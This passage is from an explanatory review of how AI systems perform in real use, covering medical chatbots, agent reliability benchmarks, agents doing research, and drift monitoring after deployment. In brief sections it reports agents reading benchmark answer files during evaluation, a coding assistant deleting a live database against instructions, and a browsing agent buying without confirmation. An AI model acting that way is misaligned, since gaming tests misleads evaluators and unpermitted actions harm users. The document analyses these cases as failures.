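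The table shows that the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out important information in 16 of them. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more details later.

The rest of the loss came after the model had answered. A conversation contained 2.21 suggested conditions on average, of which 34% were right. Users' final lists were right 38.7% of the time, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. The models were also inconsistent, which made choosing harder. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

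Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). This is a little like Gick and Holyoak's experiment, in which students remembered the story of the general but didn't use it to solve the tumour problem. In this study, though, the model had the knowledge and the user made the decision. Users didn't know what information the model lacked, and their messages didn't show what they themselves needed to know. Doctors solve part of this problem by asking questions, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

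The gap between models and people may be somewhat smaller than it looks. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for all relevant conditions may well name more. The participants were also imagining an illness from a written description, whereas someone who is ill can notice new symptoms and may be frightened.

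Two common ways of testing medical chatbots, exam questions and simulated patients, would not have revealed the problem. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored over 80% where the people using them scored under 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they struggled with different scenarios.

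The data come from August to October 2024, so the models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but say it's unclear whether their users would benefit. Missing medical knowledge caused few of the failures, so adding more of it alone probably wouldn't help much. Users might benefit a great deal from better questions and one clear recommendation.

### A chatbot that reads the clinician's notes

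Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model with medically trained users at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care at these clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the model. The model read the notes that officers typed during the visit and made recommendations automatically, so officers did not have to decide what to ask it. They could accept or ignore the recommendations.

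This also tested transfer, because most of what language models learn about medicine comes from rich countries, where diseases, drugs and ways of writing notes are different. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The officers with the model also wrote better notes. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times those of the other officers, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The model cost about four US cents per patient.

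It is less clear that the model improved patients' outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which had 1,088 patients with the model and 401 without. But the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial didn't show that the model helped patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

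Officers fully followed only 19.5% of the serious warnings that the experts reviewed, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The experts thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4% of these cases. Using the notes meant that nobody had to write a good question, but officers still had to act on the answer.

The trial is good evidence that a language model can give useful advice in a setting unlike most of its training data. It is weaker evidence about the effects of that advice, because better notes don't by themselves make patients healthier. Some benefit to patients is plausible, since an earlier study of 40,000 visits in the same group of clinics linked a nearly identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

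### Succeeding four times out of five

An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database, without waiting for a person after each step. A user can ignore a bad answer from a chatbot, but an agent may have already sent an email or refunded a ticket by the time the user notices the mistake.

Developers usually report the share of tasks an agent completes, but very different agents can have the same average. The two in this made-up example both complete 80% of their tasks.

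| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| How it succeeds | Always solves four tasks in five, never the fifth | Solves every task on 80% of tries |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks it would solve five times in a row | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Users can learn which tasks to give Agent A, but Agent B can fail at any task, including one it did perfectly the day before. If a job requires Agent B to succeed at all ten of its tasks, it will finish the job about 11% of the time. To finish 90% of such jobs, it would need to succeed at each task 99% of the time.

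The last row uses a measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed,

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. It is 1 if the result is always the same and 0 if it is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The first version of the study scored every task with mixed results as 0, until four readers pointed out the mistake.

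Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench, and ran each task five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and combining what they contain. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent talks to customers and can change their bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

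According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the airline tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.829. It was therefore much more like Agent A than Agent B. Five runs per task make an agent look slightly more consistent than it is, because on some tasks it gets the same result five times by luck. If the runs were independent, GPT-5.5's score would fall to about 0.79 with many more runs.

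GPT-5.5 did worse on GAIA's open-ended questions than on τ-bench's customer service tasks. Its accuracy on GAIA was 62.8%, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Its score on a broader measure of consistency, which also covers the agent's steps and costs, was 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. An agent's record in customer service is therefore a poor guide to how dependably it would do research.

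Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the reliability of AI agents improved only slightly over two years in which their accuracy rose rapidly. They calculate reliability by averaging scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

But the comparison partly reflects how reliability is measured, because agents can score well by failing consistently. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that this small model from 2024 completed only 20.5% of the tasks. But its outcome consistency was 0.761, because it failed most tasks every time, and its overall reliability was 0.70, compared with 0.89 for GPT-5.5. An agent that improves from always failing to succeeding half the time becomes more useful but less consistent. The researchers deliberately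 separated reliability from ability, so a reliability score is of little use without the accuracy score.

### What throws an agent off

Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by rerunning the tasks with three kinds of change. They made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data that tools returned, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. An agent's score is its success rate after the change divided by its original success rate, capped at 1.

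On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents, the median agent lost 13% of its success rate when instructions were reworded, 4% when formats changed, and nothing when tools failed. A person would probably have the opposite difficulty, hardly noticing the new wording but perhaps giving up on a broken booking system. The agents may handle failed tools better because a failed tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again, whereas an agent that misunderstands an instruction gets no such signal.

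Some of the new instructions may also not have been quite equivalent to the originals. GPT-4o wrote them, and a small change in meaning can make a task harder, as it did with some of the altered riddles. The score can also hide changes that users would notice. An agent that fails five tasks it used to solve and solves five it used to fail will still get a perfect 1.

An agent that sometimes fails is easier to work with if it can tell when it has failed. After each task, researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, then scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, as in tests of medical models. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination, which here means being more confident about successes than failures, has improved much less.

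Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence on all 100. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a supervisor with time to check only 20 tasks choose which ones. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on the airline tasks. The most accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker, which got 80% of tasks right, scored only 0.54 overall.

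Both sets of tasks are small samples of what people use agents for, and the researchers tried only one harness on each. The use of simulated customers is another weakness, because Bean and colleagues' simulated patients matched real ones poorly. How much an agent's failures matter depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review what they write. An agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten can be a good assistant but still be unfit to handle refunds unsupervised.

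### The right skill in the wrong situation

While checking their results, the Princeton researchers found that some agents had gained access to the answers to GAIA's questions. The harness stored the correct answer in a file the agent could open, and the names of other folders showed which test it was taking. In many cases an agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers have since closed these routes.

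The agents searched the web, recognised a useful page and extracted the right line from it, which are the skills a GAIA question is supposed to test. An office worker who asks an agent for a fact would be happy if it found the answer already written down. The same behaviour is cheating only because the situation is a test, and the agent either didn't take that into account or had no reason to act on it. As with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, competent performance can hide the fact that a system is doing the wrong thing.

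Outside a test, such a mistake can harm users. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that bought something without waiting for the user to confirm. Deleting a database and completing a purchase are ordinary skills for such agents, but these agents used them without permission, so more practice at either skill wouldn't have prevented the mistakes.

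An average also hides how severe such failures are, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately. In the airline tasks, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were minor. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Doing research without an answer to check

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work where nobody can specify a correct answer in advance. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. Because the papers weren't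 public, the agents couldn't have memorised their findings or looked them up.

For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, computers for experiments and full web access. One of the original paper's authors then graded the resulting paper from 1 to 6, as if reviewing it for the conference. The paper on personas got 2, a "reject", and the one on distribution shift got 1, a "strong reject".

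The agents did the engineering without help, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the harness. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing folder and repaired it. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. had surveyed beforehand expected errors like this to stop the agents. This kind of transfer is useful because nobody had prepared the agents for these particular projects.

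The research went wrong early, when the agents dropped their initial ideas, which were much like those in the original work, after quick tests on small or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't reveal distribution shift, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their money unspent.

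The agents could send their drafts to AI reviewers, including a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither went back to look for a better approach. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, despite the nine-page limit in the instructions.

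This looks like a failure to apply knowledge. The agents had the page limit and the criticism of their weak experiments, but neither changed what they did. Someone who thinks intelligence is mostly knowledge could answer that the agents lacked a researcher's sense of when a negative result is worth believing, which people acquire over years of projects. If so, it should be possible to teach, but it is hard to see how an agent would practise it, because no program can check whether a research question has been answered well. Programs can check whether code runs faster, and Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which developers report that agents beat human experts at tasks with a measurable score.

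Two papers are a small sample, and the graders weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and were co-authors of the study. The study also didn't compare the AI with a person who had only six days. Peer review is unreliable as well. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Scores this low are unlikely to be bad luck, though, and Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews so that others can judge them.

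The agents might have done better with another model or harness, but Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. More capable models have come out since, and they plan to test some of them on more papers.

It is harder to tell whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers deserved to be rejected and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. If the AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train agents, and progress might be quick.

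## Detecting failure after deployment

A bank may have to wait a year to learn whether its model predicted defaults accurately, whereas a weather service can check today's forecast tomorrow. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 100 customers with a predicted default rate of 5%. After twelve months, the bank can compare the number of defaults with the five it expected. Even then the evidence is weak, because with an accurate model, nine or more customers would still default about 6% of the time.

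Operators may learn late, or never, whether a system's output was correct. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint. A bank also can't observe whether the loan applicants it refused would have repaid. When the correct answers are late or missing, operators can compare new data with old, estimate accuracy without those answers, pass doubtful cases to people, or pay someone to label a sample.

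### Comparing new data with old

Banks often use the *population stability index* (PSI). They divide customers into groups, for example by income, and compare each group's share when the model was built (q) with its share now (p):

PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

A group whose share stays the same adds nothing, and any change adds a positive amount. If two groups go from 50/50 to 70/30, the index is

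(0.7 − 0.5) · ln(0.7 / 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) · ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, calls a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 very slight, 0.1 to 0.2 minor and anything higher significant. Another common rule raises the upper threshold to 0.25. A change from a 50/50 split to 70/30 falls in the middle band under both rules, but a change to 72/28 gives a PSI of 0.21, which is significant only under *Metric Hub*'s rule.

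These rules don't account for the number of customers. In a sample of 20 from an unchanged 50/50 population, chance alone produces a split at least as uneven as 70/30 about 12% of the time, but in a sample of 2,000 it almost never does. Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, detect even very small changes when samples are large. With 100,000 customers, a test would flag a change from 50/50 to 51/49, although the PSI is only 0.0004.

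A small group can also dominate the index. A group that grows from 0.5% to 8% of customers adds 0.21 to the index by itself. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that this can cause false alarms, and derives a standard error so that banks can test whether a change in the index is larger than chance would explain.

Monitoring only the average predicted risk is simpler but can miss a change completely. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that one attribute may shift towards safer customers while another shifts towards riskier ones, leaving the average unchanged.

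### Alarms about harmless changes

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) say in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that hospitals commonly monitor a model's performance but less often its inputs. They tested input monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived, from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their software compared new images and a model's outputs for them with earlier images and outputs. The software detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, but the model's average AUC hardly changed.

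The alarm reflected a real change in the patients, but it didn't show that the model had become worse. Although the average score stayed steady, the model could still have become worse at detecting some diseases. In other tests, average scores moved by less than 3% while scores for individual diseases changed more.

The software's sensitivity also varied in ways that Kore and colleagues couldn't explain. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With only 500 images, it never detected a change in the share of men. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

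Monitoring software can even raise an alarm over a change that doesn't affect the model's answers. If the last step of a network adds two numbers, changing them from 3 and 5 to 4 and 4 leaves the result the same. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made changes of this kind inside two chest X-ray models. Software that monitored the models' internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while software that monitored their outputs raised none.

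The rest of the study gives less clear support for monitoring only outputs. Badea and colleagues also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their brightness. Signals from the outputs better predicted how much worse the models' probability estimates became, while a signal from the internal numbers best predicted the loss in AUC. The better signal therefore depends on which kind of failure matters. Both models also did too poorly on these X-rays to meet the study's own minimum standard, so the results are evidence about monitoring methods rather than about safety in a clinic.

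### One change with two possible causes

Leest and colleagues describe a music service that uses a model to predict which subscribers will cancel. If recorded listening suddenly drops, subscribers may be losing interest and about to cancel, or the software that combines two tables may have failed and filled in zeros for people who still listen every day. The service should consider retraining the model in the first case and repair the software in the second.

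Reliably estimating the model's performance also requires knowing the cause. Leest and colleagues simulated both problems with real data and tried two ways of estimating performance from old, labelled records. One assumes that the customers have changed and gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones. The other assumes that only the records have changed and keeps the old outcomes. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are right.

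| What happened | Assuming no change | Assuming customers changed | Assuming records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The tables failed to combine | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When both problems occurred, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording failures of the data software as they happen, then reproducing them on old data with known answers. This works only for the parts of the software that are monitored.

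### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer. If these confidences were well calibrated, their average would equal the model's accuracy. But neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar data, so the average can overstate their accuracy. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes this risk for radar systems whose surroundings change.

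Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which counts confident answers instead of averaging them. With made-up numbers, it works as follows:

1. Test the model on 1,000 held-out cases with known answers. Suppose it gets 90% right.
2. Find the confidence level that 10% of these cases fall below. Suppose it is 0.7.
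3. Run the model on new cases and count how many fall below 0.7.
4. If 16% do, estimate the new accuracy as 84%.

The method's estimate can be accurate even if some answers above 0.7 are wrong. Among the 1,000 test cases, there might be 40 wrong answers above 0.7 and 40 right answers below it. These cancel out, and the estimate for new cases is accurate if the two groups remain equal in number. If wrong answers above 0.7 become more common than right answers below it, the estimate will be too high.

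On natural changes to ImageNet pictures, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence after calibration. ATC did much worse when familiar categories contained new kinds of things, as would happen if a model learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. Its average errors on four such tests ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

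Overall accuracy is also of limited use when a disease is rare. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each class, so it can also estimate measures such as sensitivity. They report that its estimation errors were 43% smaller than those of earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

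### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new photographs and found that each model's accuracy was close to a linear function of its accuracy on the original test set. An operator who knew this function for a new setting could predict any model's accuracy there, but estimating the function requires labeled data from that setting.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracies lay on a line, the agreement rates lay on almost the same line.

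For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of old cases and 80% of new ones, and another pair on 80% and 68%. The line through these points is

new agreement = 1.2 × old agreement − 28

A network with 85% accuracy on the old cases should therefore have about 74% on the new ones. Baek and colleagues use many more pairs and stretch the scale near 0% and 100% before fitting the line. Where the relationship held, their estimates were off by no more than about two percentage points on average.

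It is unclear why the lines should match, and they did so only for neural networks, not for several older types of model. But operators know not to rely on the estimate if the agreement rates don't lie close to a line, as happened with tissue images from different hospitals and with images from wildlife cameras.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to raise alarms rather than to estimate accuracy. The method is meant to ignore harmless changes in the data, and the paper proves that it can under certain assumptions about the change.

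### Where these estimates fail

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting performance without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. It measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation to the true ranking, and a negative score means the method tended to rank worse models higher.

| New data | ATC | Agreement |
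|---|---|---|
| Small pictures with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| The rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.99 | >0.99 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Faces of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays of one difficult group of patients | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Earlier studies had mostly tested failure-detection methods on artificially damaged data, where they do best. These methods can fail when a model has learned a shortcut. In one case, most blond people in the training pictures were women, so the models learned to rely on sex and confidently classified blond men as not blond. The shortcut caused the wrong answers and also made the models' confidence misleading. This failure didn't occur when Yu and colleagues tested separate groups without such a shortcut.

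*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports that estimates from both confidence and agreement were far too high on some real graph data.

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can determine a model's accuracy from labelled old data and unlabelled new data without assumptions about how the situation changed. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have a disease. Of those patients, 90% have a cough, compared with 30% of the others. A simple model that calls everyone with a cough ill is wrong 20% of the time. Later, the share of patients with a cough falls from 60% to 36%.

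| Why fewer patients have a cough | Model's new error rate |
|---|---|
| A pharmacy next door now treats many people with coughs | 17% |
| The disease has become rarer | 28% |

If the pharmacy takes some of the coughing patients at random, a cough is just as strong a sign of disease among the patients who still come to the clinic. If the disease becomes rarer instead, a larger share of the coughs comes from healthy people. In both cases, 36% of the clinic's patients have a cough, so its unlabelled data can't show whether the model has improved or become worse.

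### Failures that leave the inputs unchanged

A model can also become less accurate without any visible change in its input data. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe models that predict whether people who have fallen behind on a debt will pay. If prices or interest rates rise, people with the same recorded attributes may become less able to pay. Suppose the default rate in a group rises from 10% to 20%. If the distribution of recorded attributes stays the same, the population stability index (PSI) is zero despite the increase in defaults.

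When the correct answers change but the inputs don't, confidence and agreement can't be used to detect the failure, because models give the same outputs for the same inputs. Ben-David and colleagues' bound has the same limitation. The operator needs some of the new answers or another reason to suspect a change, such as news of rising interest rates.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

An operator can reduce the harm from mistakes by having a model answer only when its confidence is high enough and pass other cases to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the model answers. For example, a model might have high confidence in 600 of 1,000 cases, medium confidence in 300 and low confidence in 100. Its coverage is 60% if it answers only the high-confidence cases, and 90% if it also answers the medium-confidence ones.

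| Cases the model answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 80 | 8% |
| High and medium confidence | 90% | 42 | 4.7% |
| High confidence only | 60% | 12 | 2% |

Passing the 100 least certain cases to a person prevents nearly half the errors. Reducing the error rate to 2% requires passing on another 300. How many cases to pass on depends on how serious a mistake would be, how much the person's time costs and how often that person would be wrong.

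These figures may not hold in a new setting. If the model has low confidence in 30% of cases there, the staff will receive three times as many cases as they planned for, much as Waymo's remote staff received too many requests during the power cut. If it is confidently wrong, as with the blond men, the dangerous cases will never reach a person.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested this approach on camera images of the throat and digestive tract under changed conditions, and reports that passing on uncertain cases was useful for both. A related technique, *conformal prediction*, gives a set of possible answers instead of one, such as "pneumonia or bronchitis", and can guarantee that the set contains the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. But the basic guarantee requires new cases to be interchangeable with those used to set up the method, and distribution shift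 breaks that assumption.

### Checking a sample

The most direct method is to pick recent cases at random, find the right answers and count the model's mistakes. Suppose a model was 90% accurate when it was deployed, and its operator wants to know if it has fallen to 85%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the fall. The number of cases to check is approximately

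n = [ (1.645 · √(0.90 · 0.10) + 0.842 · √(0.85 · 0.15)) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 253

The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance at each accuracy. 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. With 253 cases, a model that is still 90% accurate should get about 228 right, and one that is 85% accurate should get about 215. The operator would raise the alarm at about 219 correct answers or fewer.

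Detecting a smaller drop, from 90% to 87.5%, requires far more cases, about 950. Rare conditions are even harder to monitor. To detect a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, a clinic needs 253 patients who have the disease. If 5% of its patients have it, the clinic would need to establish the correct diagnosis for about 5,060 randomly chosen patients. Checking only the patients the model flagged would take less work, but it would leave out the cases the model missed.

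Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. An operator who checks a new sample every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a stricter limit or a method designed for repeated checks.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. A second model predicts the answers, and the labelled cases are used to correct its predictions. Suppose the predictions imply that the deployed model has an error rate of 8% across thousands of new cases. On a random sample that people have labelled, the predictions imply 7% but the true rate is 10%. Adding that three-point difference gives an estimate of 11%. In the study's experiments, each step used only one labelled case for every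 15 unlabelled ones. Accurate predictions reduce the number of labels needed, but poor ones help little.

The labels have to be reliable. Kore and colleagues point out that software that extracts diagnoses from doctors' notes may itself get worse when the patients change. Hospital staff may also prevent the event a model predicted, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

### What regulators ask for

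In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in everyday use. Its questions covered which measures and data to use, what should trigger a closer look, and how to respond when performance declines. The request did not create any new duties.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must also have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after sale. The Act doesn't prescribe a drift measure or sample size, but a provider that tracked only the PSI would hardly satisfy the duty, since the index doesn't measure performance.

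These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
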